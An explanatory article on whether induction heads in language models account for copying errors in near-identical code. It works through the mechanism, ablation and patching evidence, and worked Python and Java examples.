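# Can induction heads explain language models' errors on near-identical code?

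## Copying from the prompt, near-identical code and the claim to be tested

Induction heads are small components of language models that continue a repeated passage the way it went the first time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified them in 2021 in a two-layer toy model, and later work has found them in models of many sizes. Programmers now use language models to write and check code, which often contains passages that are nearly identical. For example, the function that handles a table's rows may differ by a single word from the one that handles its columns. When a model writes the second function but uses the word from the first, copying is a plausible explanation, and some authors name induction heads as the cause. That claim is about what happens inside the model, and it could be right for some errors and wrong for others that look much the same in the output.

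### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The variable name `iterator2` may become two tokens, `iterator` and `2`. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of `p1` is higher than that of `p2` by 1, `p1` is about 2.7 times as likely, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. A component can therefore cause an error by adding a little to a wrong token's logit, even when the rest of the model gives the right token a slightly higher logit.

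Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. For each position in the text the model keeps a running representation, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the result as a plain sum:

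running representation = input token + everything the attention heads have added + everything the MLPs have added

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives each of those positions a weight (it "attends" more to some than to others), collects information in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the running representation. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, and researchers often find remembered facts there. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can remove one head and let everything else run, but many components may also contribute to a wrong prediction.

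An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token or passage and attends to the token that came next. This step is called prefix matching, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer. The induction head then raises the logit of the token it attends to, which makes the model more likely to repeat the earlier continuation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. At the next "Michael", the head favours "Jordan" over "Jackson" or "Faraday".

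Researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, so that the models could not rely on patterns learned in training. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit. Heads do this to varying degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses an average attention of 0.3 and counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, on sequences of length 128. At length 2,048, one of those ordinary models predicted the repeated half worse than a uniform guess would have, even though the repeat lay within the length of text it was trained on. A model can therefore have induction heads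 and still fail to copy, and a head's high score on random tokens does not show what it does in a Java file.

### Ablation and activation patching

To learn whether a component causes an error, researchers interfere with it. In an ablation they disable it, by setting its output to zero or to an average, and let the rest of the model run as usual. In activation patching they run the model on two different prompts and replace an internal value in one run with the value from the other. Barez and colleagues use the same formula for both:

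effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's value replaced)

M is any number that measures the behaviour being studied. For a copying error, a sensible choice is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one.

Patching can show what information a head carries, whereas ablation shows only that the model depends on the head's output. For example, two prompts might be identical except that an earlier function uses the name `total` in one and `count` in the other. If an experimenter moves one head's output from the `count` run into the `total` run and the model now writes `count`, that head carries the copied name. Rahman (2026), in *From Observation to Explanation*, a summary of doctoral work on code models, reports an early result of this kind. In two code models of 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, substituting the context shifted the model's choice between two names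 for one library, `cv2` and `opencv`. Rahman concludes that the choice depends on retrieval from the context and that missing knowledge does not cause such errors.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it (ablation) weakens the behaviour. A set of components is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the experimenter overwrites everything outside it with values from a run on an altered prompt. Barez and colleagues note that researchers rarely find a small set that is both necessary and sufficient, and that the sets they find typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Ablation can also mislead, for instance when another part of the model makes up for the missing one.

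### The hypothesis of 2022

Induction heads became known for a claim about in-context learning, a term with two meanings. Many people use it for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly to mean that models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more context. They measure this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, where a high loss means the model gave the actual next token a low probability. They average over all sorts of text, of which code was a small part.

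"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but calls its evidence "preliminary and indirect". The hypothesis requires heads that do more than literal copying. They would have to match passages that are merely similar and continue with something similar to what followed. For example, a head in one of the paper's larger models helped to translate a sentence by attending to the right word in another language. This matters for code because a head of that kind could continue from an earlier function even if somebody had renamed the variables.

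The causal evidence comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations, all in models with at most six layers. In small models with attention heads but no MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute, but Olsson and colleagues considered the results only suggestive on whether they are the main mechanism. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads and show little in-context learning, but they acquired it when their design was modified to let a single layer do the matching.

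For large models, up to 13 billion parameters, the case rests mainly on timing. Early in training, in the window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and induction heads appear in the same window. That is a striking coincidence, and it recurs in every model with more than one layer. It remains a correlation. The authors themselves point out that other heads which build on the output of earlier heads may form at the same moment, and that in a big enough model those could do more of the work. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, partly because the cost of a full set grows faster than the model does. Their own grading of the evidence runs as follows:

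| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

One example in the paper resembles the errors people now report in code. The authors ran a model over the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the induction heads had formed, the model predicted that "Potter" less well than before. Copying what came after a word earlier helps when the text repeats itself but hurts when the text departs from the pattern. The authors present the passage only as an illustration, and a lower probability for the right word doesn't necessarily mean the model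 would output a wrong one.

In later tests on small models, induction heads contributed to copying but were not solely responsible for it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and compared the effect on a copying test with that of disabling random heads. The effect was clear in two models, weaker in a third, and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm or more. In the smallest model, disabling the MLP changed the score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from a second, correlated group of heads that also affects in-context learning.

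People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat the idea. Rahman's summary credits Olsson and colleagues with identifying induction heads as the circuit behind in-context learning "across all transformer models", which is much more than they claimed. It also calls this sort of circuit analysis "virtually absent" for code models in software engineering research, so the stronger claim did not come from new evidence about code.

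### The hypothesis as a diagnosis

*IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper published in April 2026, uses the induction-head hypothesis to diagnose errors in a model's code. The benchmark consists of 125 programming problems from industry, split into 579 smaller ones, and was used to test a range of models. An appendix covers the errors of one model, the proprietary Doubao-1.6. In a type of failure called context confusion, terms from the problem description turn up in the program as invalid syntax or undefined variables. For example, a description mentions K-nearest neighbours, and the C++ code then uses an undeclared variable `K`. *IndustryCode* attributes these errors to induction heads becoming "over-activated" by the description and the model failing to inhibit the copying.

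Zeng and colleagues sorted the model's outputs into kinds of failure. They did not measure any attention heads, show attention weights, or disable or patch any component. Their "ablation studies" switch the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, on and off. With thinking on, context confusion rose from 1.9% to 29.2%, while reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%. The percentages fit two explanations of the rise equally well. The extra text in the context may give the model more to copy from, or, as the main part of the paper says, the model may fail to keep its reasoning separate from the final code.

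An example in the appendix counts against the diagnosis, or at least against its wording. In a problem about a vegetation index, Doubao's program includes a line of background about the index as bare text, which won't compile. The correct program, from Claude Opus 4.5, includes a longer version of the background, but in comments. Both models reproduced the description. Doubao's program fails because the comment marks are missing, and "over-activated" copying does not explain why it left them out.

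The diagnosis could still be right, since a copying component would produce terms that reappear word for word. But Olsson and colleagues stress that induction heads are only some of the many copying heads in transformers. To attribute the stray `K` to an induction head, one would have to identify an earlier passage that matches the current text and is followed by `K`, which the appendix does not do.

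### Three situations

Two functions are near-identical if they differ by only one or a few tokens, which may change what the functions do. The point of difference is the first token where they diverge. Up to that point, a model that merely copies one function will also write the other correctly. Errors on such code arise in at least three situations, and "copying" means something different in each.

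**Situation A: the similar code is in the prompt, and the model writes a variant of it.** Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, describe a Java function that compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator for each:

```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator iterator2 = // correct: p2.getPathIterator(null);
```

GPT-3.5 completed the second line with `p1.getPathIterator(null)`. An induction head could produce this error, because `iterator` followed by a digit and an equals sign had appeared earlier, and `p1` came next. The two lines already differed at the digit, and the error occurs at the second place where they should differ.

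The faulty line in this example may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data, because the original project's programmers once made the same mistake and later fixed it. Across the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested, 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. We can't tell from such a match whether the model copied from the line above or recalled the faulty line from training.

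Situation A arises whenever programmers ask a model to fit existing code into a new place. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), models that had to adapt reused code overlooked its conflicts with the new surroundings in nearly 60% of cases and reproduced the faulty code as if it were correct. When the researchers asked for explanations of failed cases, the models missed the conflict in 98% of them. One reply was that the code needed no change. A model that doesn't detect the need for a change may repeat the old code for that reason alone, whether or not a copying head strongly promotes repeating it.

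**Situation B: the model knows the similar function only from training.** The prompt contains the altered version and nothing to compare it with. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made such cases by changing one operator, keyword or number in a working program, for example `a + b` to `a - b`, and asking models what the program returns. A binary search, which their collection includes, shows how little it takes:

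```python
def binary_search(lst, value):
    left, right = 0, len(lst) - 1
    while left < right:          # the usual version has <=
        mid = left + (right - left) // 2
        if lst[mid] == value:
            return mid
        elif lst[mid] < value:
            left = mid + 1
        else:
            right = mid - 1
    return -1
```

When searching `[1, 3, 5]` for 5, the usual version returns 2, but this one stops a step early and returns -1. A model that answers 2 has given the usual version's output, an error that Yang and colleagues call reversion. They found it often in the older models they tested and hardly at all in the reasoning models of early 2025. An induction head works on the text in the context, and the usual version is not there, so whatever produces the 2 must draw on what the model stored in training, even though the error looks like copying.

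**Situation C: the function is in the prompt, and the model must predict its output.** Here there need be no familiar original at all. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, test models on generated functions built like this one:

```python
def g(n):
    out = [0] * 4
    out[2] = n + 35
    out[0] = n - 18
    out[3] = n - 41
    out[1] = n + 62
    return out
```

For `n = 60` the answer is `[42, 122, 95, 19]`. The lines are nearly identical, so prefix matching has many chances to land on the wrong one. None of the four numbers in the answer occurs in the function, so a head that copies tokens can at most supply the `18` or the `62`, and something else has to do the arithmetic. Štorek and colleagues distinguish lexical recall, reproducing code from the prompt word for word, from semantic recall, using the code to work out what it does when run. Copying alone can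 explain lexical recall but not semantic recall.

The situations overlap in practice. The binary search is also an output-prediction task, and a model that reasons in writing may first repeat the function, which puts another copy into its context. For any error, it is useful to ask where the wrong token or answer could have come from.

### What an explanation has to predict

An explanation by induction heads is useful if researchers can use it to predict which wrong token will appear, where it will appear, and what will happen when someone disables the heads. They can't predict any of this from "the model copied", because almost any error in repetitive code resembles some other part of the code.

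If induction heads cause the error in the two-iterator example, the wrong token should be `p1` rather than another variable that would also compile. It should appear after the second equals sign, where the model can copy the continuation from the earlier line, and it should change with that line. If the first iterator came from a shape called `q`, the model should now write `q`. Disabling the induction heads should shrink the lead of `p1` over `p2` in the logits, and if these heads are what puts `p1` ahead, `p2` should then have the higher logit. Disabling an equal number of other heads should have much less effect. Patching the induction heads' output from the run with `q` into the original run should move the prediction towards `q`.

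The same explanation predicts very little for the binary search. No earlier occurrence in the prompt leads to the answer 2, so there is no obvious reason why disabling the heads would change it to -1. Disabling them could even cause more errors if the model needs them to keep track of the code. For the list function, an induction head might explain why a model used the constant from a neighbouring line, which would give 19 instead of 42 as the first entry, but it would not explain an answer of 43.

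## How an induction head predicts the next token in a similar function

An induction head depends on a second attention head in an earlier layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the two steps from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs, which was small enough for them to follow a prediction from the tokens to the logits. The steps are easiest to follow on a concrete piece of code. Suppose a file contains a function that adds up prices, and a programmer has typed the first line of another one for weights:

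```python
def total_price(items):
    return sum(i.price for i in items)

def total_weight(items):
```

The model should now write `return sum(i.weight for i in items)`. The programmer has already typed the functions' names, which differ. The part that the model writes should differ from the first function at the token after `i.`, where a copy would have `price`. For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token here, so `total_price` consists of `total`, `_` and `price`. A line break and the indent after it also form one token. Real models split code somewhat differently, but this doesn't affect the argument.

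### Where a head attends and what it adds

For the current position i, an attention head computes a score for every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the running representations at the two positions. W_Q and W_K are matrices, grids of numbers that the model learned in training. The first turns xᵢ into a shorter list of numbers, the query, and the second turns xⱼ into a list of the same length, the key. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the score is high when query and key are alike. (Most models also divide it by a constant.) The head then turns the scores into attention weights:

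A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

The sum runs over all positions k up to i, which makes the weights add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a lead of a few points is enough to give one position nearly all the weight. What the head contributes to the logits at position i is

logit contribution = W_U W_O Σⱼ A(i, j) W_V xⱼ

W_V extracts information from each position j, and W_O writes the weighted sum of that information into the running representation at position i. W_U converts the model's final running representation into logits. Applying W_U to the head's output gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers cover only the head's direct effect on the logits, since later layers can also use what the head has written.

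Elhage and colleagues point out that these formulas split into two independent parts. W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it adds from there. Because the parts are independent, a head in their one-layer models that made both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely also had to make the errors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Similarly, in the code example, a given amount of attention to the earlier `price` raises the logit of `price` just as much in `total_weight` as it would in another function about prices. The new function's name can prevent the error only by changing where the head attends or by acting through other parts of the model.

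### The previous-token head

After the model writes `return sum(i.`, an induction head can help by attending to the earlier `price`, which followed `i.` the first time. But nothing in the token `price` itself connects it with a dot. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) states that the circuit needs two layers because the token to copy and the current token "initially have no shared information".

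A previous-token head attends from each position j to the one before it, so that A(j, j−1) is close to 1, and adds information about that earlier token to the running representation at j. This information is like a tag. The `price` in the body of the first function has a tag for `.`, the `for` after it has a tag for `price`, and so on through the file.

In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these tags. In the simplest case its score is roughly

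score(i, j) ≈ eᵢ · (W eⱼ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the embedding of the current token (the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model), eⱼ₋₁ is the embedding of the token before position j, and W combines the matrices of the two heads. If W yields a high score whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. The content of the attended token plays no part in this. The head would attend to that position just as strongly if the first function had summed `i.cost`, and would then raise the logit of `cost`.

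Elhage and colleagues could check this in the weights. For every induction head in their model, the matrix W favoured matches between identical tokens, and the output matrices raised the logit of the attended token. The modified one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues provide another test. In those models each key was a mixture of the current and the previous token's key,

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

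with s a number between 0 and 1 that the model learned separately for each head. This gives the head the shifted key for free, which is why a single layer was enough for them.

Evidence from larger models is more limited. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight or nine previous-token heads in models with about a billion parameters and measured how often the top prediction was correct on artificial repeated sequences. The share fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not lower it. The two-step account predicts this result, but the intact models already got nearly everything wrong on this test. The two steps are much easier to distinguish in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which trained a small transformer only on a synthetic matching task. Around training step 200, its first-layer heads became previous-token heads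 and its second-layer heads became induction heads, and the loss dropped at the same time.

There is at least one other way to build an induction head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found signs of a mechanism that uses token positions. Suppose the first dot is token 14. An earlier head attends from the second dot to the first and copies the first dot's position to the second. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to token 15, which is `price`. The prediction is the same as before, but this circuit doesn't need a previous-token head, so disabling one would not necessarily stop the copying.

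### From match to copy

A match can draw nearly all of the head's attention, as some invented scores illustrate. At the second dot, the head can attend to 36 positions, including the current one and a special token at the start of the text. If the position of the earlier `price` scores 10, the start token 6 and every other position 0, `price` receives 98% of the attention. Without a match, the start token would receive 92%. Elhage and colleagues observed this default to the start token in their model, and found that heads tend to take very little information from such default positions. An induction head therefore has little effect on text that doesn't repeat itself.

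The table shows the head's prediction at each step through the whole line, assuming it always attends to the place where the longest stretch of earlier text matches. At each step the preceding tokens are the correct ones, including `weight`.

| Current token | Matching tokens in a row | What came next in the earlier text | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 5 | `return` | `return` |
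| `return` | 6 | `sum` | `sum` |
| `sum` | 7 | `(` | `(` |
| `(` | 8 | `i` | `i` |
| `i` | 9 | `.` | `.` |
| `.` | 10 | `price` | `weight` |
| `weight` | 1 | `(` | `for` |
| `for` | 1 | `i` | `i` |
| `i` | 2 | `in` | `in` |
| `in` | 3 | `items` | `items` |
| `items` | 4 | `)` | `)` |

A head that matched only the current token would have trouble at the bracket and at `i`, because both also occur elsewhere followed by different tokens. At the dot, matching one token is enough to predict `price`, which follows the only earlier dot in the file.

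Matching more of the preceding tokens makes the error at the dot more likely. The last ten tokens there match the first function, which is the longest match anywhere in the line. The token that distinguishes the two functions, the `weight` in the new name, is one token further back. Including it would make the match slightly worse, but the head still couldn't find a better one, since `weight` has never followed `i.` in this file. Prefix matching can weaken the induction head's prediction of `price`, but it can't make the head predict `weight` in this example.

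The head's next prediction depends on which token the model writes. If the model writes `price`, the match continues to eleven tokens and the head correctly predicts `for` and the rest of the line. The finished function compiles, and if the items have both a price and a weight, it runs without errors but returns the wrong total. If the model writes `weight`, the match breaks. The only earlier `weight` is in the function's name, where a bracket follows it, so the head now favours `i.weight(`, which would be a method call. Another part of the model has to predict `for`. After that, the old and new functions match again, and the head correctly predicts the remaining four tokens.

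### Competition with other evidence

The induction head only adds to the logits, and other components add to them too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copying gives `price` a logit of 6, the function's name gives `weight` a logit of 4, and nothing else affects either. Between the two, the probability of `price` is

exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)) ≈ 0.88

A model that always writes the most likely token would make the error every time, and one that samples from its probabilities would make it in about 88% of the cases where it writes one of the two tokens. If the name contributed 8 instead of 4, `price` would drop to 12%. The error therefore requires both strong copying and weak opposing evidence. An experimenter who finds an induction head attending to `price` at the dot has shown only that copying is strong, and a model that gets the function right may contain the same head.

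The evidence for `weight` may come from training, if the model learned that a function called `total_` something usually adds up that something. Or it may come from another kind of copying head, which attends to `weight` in the function's name. In that case copying would produce both the right answer and the wrong one, and it would be misleading to describe the error as copying overriding understanding.

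Some heads also lower the logit of a token that other heads have promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, head 10.7. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to that appearance and reduces the token's logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports results for three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on sentences in which one name occurs twice and the correct continuation is another name. In each model, the head that helped most attended to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, with direct effects of −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. This suppression developed later in training than the copying it counteracts, so a partly trained model can make copying errors that it later stops making.

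Neither work tested code, and it isn't obvious that suppression would help with `total_weight`. Both `price` and `weight` have already appeared in the file, so a head that reduces repeated tokens could also lower the right one. A more specific head would be more useful, one that matches prefixes like an induction head but lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few of these in their models with more than 16 layers. At the second dot, such a head would attend to `price` and make it less likely. But its definition doesn't restrict it to places where the copy would be wrong, so it would presumably oppose the induction heads at the other tokens too.

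### One wrong token in forty

Training can produce a component that causes such errors because it rewards a model for each token it predicts well, and near-identical functions have many tokens in common. Suppose, in another invented example, that one token has changed in a function of 40. Copying raises the probability of the right token from 50% to 95% at the 39 unchanged places and lowers it from 50% to 5% at the changed one. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, falls by about 25 in total at the 39 places and rises by 2.3 at the other. Unless other components can take over at the changed token, copying everywhere therefore gives a much lower total loss than not copying.

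Token accuracy alone does not show how often a model gets a whole function right. On every function like this one, a pure copier that writes out the old version gets 39 of 40 tokens right, or 97.5%, but it never gets the whole function right because it writes the old token where the two versions differ. A model with an independent 2.5% chance of error at each token also averages 97.5% token accuracy, but it gets the whole function right with probability 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%.

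Average accuracy over tokens doesn't distinguish these two models, and whole-function accuracy alone doesn't show where the failures occur. Detecting copying requires checking separately which token the model produced at the point where the functions differ. A model can have low average loss on repeated text, the usual evidence that induction heads are useful, and still fail at exactly the tokens a programmer cares about.

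### How well the simple account fits real heads

The circuit described so far is the simplest one that works. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of a real induction head it captures in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used causal scrubbing, in which the experimenter states which parts of a computation matter for a prediction and replaces everything else with values from an unrelated text. If that hypothesis is correct, the predictions should hardly get worse.

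When the induction heads worked entirely from unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap of 0.053 it recovered:

| What the hypothesis keeps | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Query: only the current token | 51% |
| Key: only the preceding token, by way of the previous-token head | 79% |
| Copied information: only the attended token | 90% |
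| All three restrictions at once | 35% |

The simple account thus leaves out most of what the heads contribute, even in a toy model. It is most accurate about what the heads copy and least accurate about the query, which under this account should depend only on the current token but evidently depends on more. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis step by step. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads brought the combined figure to 62%. Letting queries and keys also depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and accounting for these raised the figure to 86%. It reached 89% when the researchers also accounted for irregularities in the previous-token head, which often attends elsewhere around quotation marks or after "a" and "an".

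The 89% figure is for a hypothesis that permits many more routes through the model, so it would naturally recover more. All the figures also come from tokens that the researchers selected because induction helps predict what follows them. The corresponding figures for text in general were lower.

The simple account scored better in a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced the attention of individual heads with an idealised rule and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend to the previous token" recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the start of the text and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The 65% and the 35% are compatible because Scherlis's rule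 fixed only where the induction head attends, whereas causal scrubbing also restricted what it copies.

In both experiments, real heads used more than one token of the preceding text, and other work supports this. In a correction to one of their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of their induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that induction heads which had seemed redundant specialise in long or short matches. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a token that follows a two-token match receives more than twice as much attention as one that follows a one-token match, and a token that follows a three-token match receives even more. In `total_weight`, the simple circuit already favours the wrong token, `price`, and using more of the preceding text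 would strengthen that preference, because all of `sum(i.` matches, not just the dot.

In the same work, the classic one-token route accounts for under 2% of all attention on prose. This is a reason not to assume that most of a model's attention goes to induction. But a head can still be important at the tokens where it finds a match, and prose has fewer exact repeats than a file of similar functions.

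### Matches on meaning

In a large commercial model, the matching is looser still. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its internal representations into features, which are patterns that researchers can label with a concept. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". As in the simple account, a feature for "Mary" at the current position interacts with a feature for "token after Mary" at the earlier "Sue". But features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interact with each other, independently of the first pair. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

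On a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", the aunt-or-uncle feature was removed from the information that determines where 3 to 10% of the heads attend. The model then stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested other typical aunts' names, so in this case matching on the kind of name was necessary for the copy. The intervention probably required so many heads because downstream heads take over when others stop attending. When the attention of the remaining heads was held fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

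In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that induction heads in the early layers of the same model often match literal tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words rhyme. The match is approximate, but the head still copies exactly, raising the logit of a line break as a literal induction head would.

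A head like this could cause the error even if the variables had different names. Suppose the programmer names the new function's parameter `parcels` and the loop variable `p`. The literal match at `p.` now covers only the dot, but a head that matches more loosely, on "a field of the thing being summed", would still find the earlier `price`. If it copied that word exactly, it would again supply the wrong one. But some heads that match loosely don't copy exactly. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a literal head scored 0.89 for copying. They suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further. A head of that type might pass on only "the field to be summed", and other components would determine the word. Whether the head caused the error would then depend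 on those components.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Much of the confusion about what induction heads explain comes from the term having two definitions, which *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes. Elhage and colleagues defined induction heads by their mechanism, a two-head circuit that they could read from the weights of a small model. Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour, because nobody could read the weights of large models in the same way.

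The test on random tokens measures a head's behaviour with two scores, so any circuit that produces that behaviour will pass. The prefix-matching score is the average attention the head gives to the expected tokens when a sequence of 25 tokens occurs four times. The copying score is the attended token's share of what the head adds to the logits of all the tokens in a sequence, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

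A behavioural induction head may use the position-based mechanism of GPT-2, or a mixture of routes like those found with causal scrubbing. *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls it overly optimistic to infer how a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model works from its activity on random tokens, because the two-head mechanism is an incomplete explanation even for a two-layer model. Descriptions of induction heads often introduce the circuit and then cite the evidence about in-context learning as if it concerned heads known to contain that circuit.

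On ordinary text, a head that passes the test may respond to grammar or meaning and use induction only when these are absent. In GPT-2 Small, four heads that rank in the top tenth on both scores play different roles in a task about names. Two influence the answer directly, and two pass information to other heads. Luger and colleagues likewise conclude that a narrow test rarely predicts how a head behaves across all kinds of text.

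A head can fail the test and still matter for copying. The discussion of the same essay mentions heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads, and whose function was not yet known. A researcher who looks for the cause of the `price` error only among heads that score high on random tokens could therefore miss the head responsible. It is safer to first find which heads make `price` more likely at the second dot in `total_weight`, then check whether they are induction heads.

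## Finding the right place to copy from when code repeats itself

The file with `total_price` offered the induction head only one earlier dot to match. Many files offer several matches with different continuations, and copying then helps only if the head attends to the right one. This function has just four assignments, but a few tokens are not enough to tell them apart:

```python
def reset(self):
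    self.x_min = 0
    self.x_max = 0
    self.y_min = 0
    self.y_max = 1
```

Suppose a model has to reproduce the function word for word, perhaps because a programmer wants the whole file back with a change elsewhere. The correct text is already in the prompt, which was not true of `total_weight`, so the model only has to copy from the right place.

### How much preceding text a match needs

In the last line of the copy, the model has written `self.y_max =` and should write `1` next. The text contains seven earlier equals signs, four in the original and three in the unfinished copy.

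| Text that has to match | Earlier places that match | What came next there |
|---|---|---|
| `=` | 7 | `0` six times, `1` once |
| `max =` | 3 | `0` twice, `1` once |
| `_max =` | 3 | `0` twice, `1` once |
| `y_max =` | 1 | `1` |

The match has to cover four tokens (`y`, `_`, `max` and `=`) to identify the right place to copy from. If it is shorter, most of the matching places are followed by `0`, partly because the model's own copy has added more places like that.

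Choosing the next line takes more context. After copying `self.y_min = 0`, the model starts a new line with `self.` and should continue with `y`. The last seven tokens, from the `_` of `y_min` to the dot, also occur at both copies of the `x_min` line, where `x` came next. Only the eighth token back, the `y` of `y_min`, distinguishes this place from those two. A model that missed it would probably write `self.x_max = 0` a second time. Copying from there leads to `self.y_min = 0` and back to the same choice, now with one more earlier example of `x` coming next, so the model could loop. The same mistake can also make it skip lines. If the model has just copied `self.x_min = 0` and continues from the place after `y_min`, it writes `self.y_max = 1` and leaves out the two lines between.

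Sibling functions can require far longer matches. If two 60-token functions differ only in their names and in a constant near the end, a match must extend about 50 tokens back from the constant to the name to tell them apart.

When there are several matches, induction heads differ in which ones they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. The phrase continued the same way each time, so attending to any repetition would have led to the right prediction. In `reset`, a head that matched only `max =` would favour `0` under all three attention patterns, because the first and latest matches are both copies of `x_max`.

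### Copying by position or by local context

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two algorithms for copying a string x₁ … xₙ into an output y₁ … yₙ. A position-based algorithm works out the index k of the next output token and retrieves xₖ. A context-based algorithm, which is the kind an induction head uses, searches the input for the last few output tokens, such as yₖ₋₃ yₖ₋₂ yₖ₋₁, and copies the token that follows them there.

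Position-based copying would be right for every string, but transformers do not learn it easily. Most current models encode positions with RoPE, which makes it easy for a head to attend a fixed distance back. But the distance from yₖ to xₖ depends on the length of the string. With two tokens between original and copy, it is 202 for a function of 200 tokens and 302 for one of 300. Wen and colleagues prove that a single layer with RoPE or a similar encoding cannot copy all strings of zeros and ones, even if the strings have at most five tokens. Two layers are enough in principle, so a large model could copy by position if it learned to do so in training.

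Context-based copying needs a simpler mechanism, and it almost always works on random text. There are 17,576 possible runs of three letters, so in a random string of 1,000 letters a given run has about a 6% chance of occurring again elsewhere. In a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones, a run of ten tokens recurs by chance about once on average, and a run has to be about 20 tokens long before a chance repeat is unlikely. If a string consists of one short block repeated over and over, the match has to extend until it reaches an irregularity.

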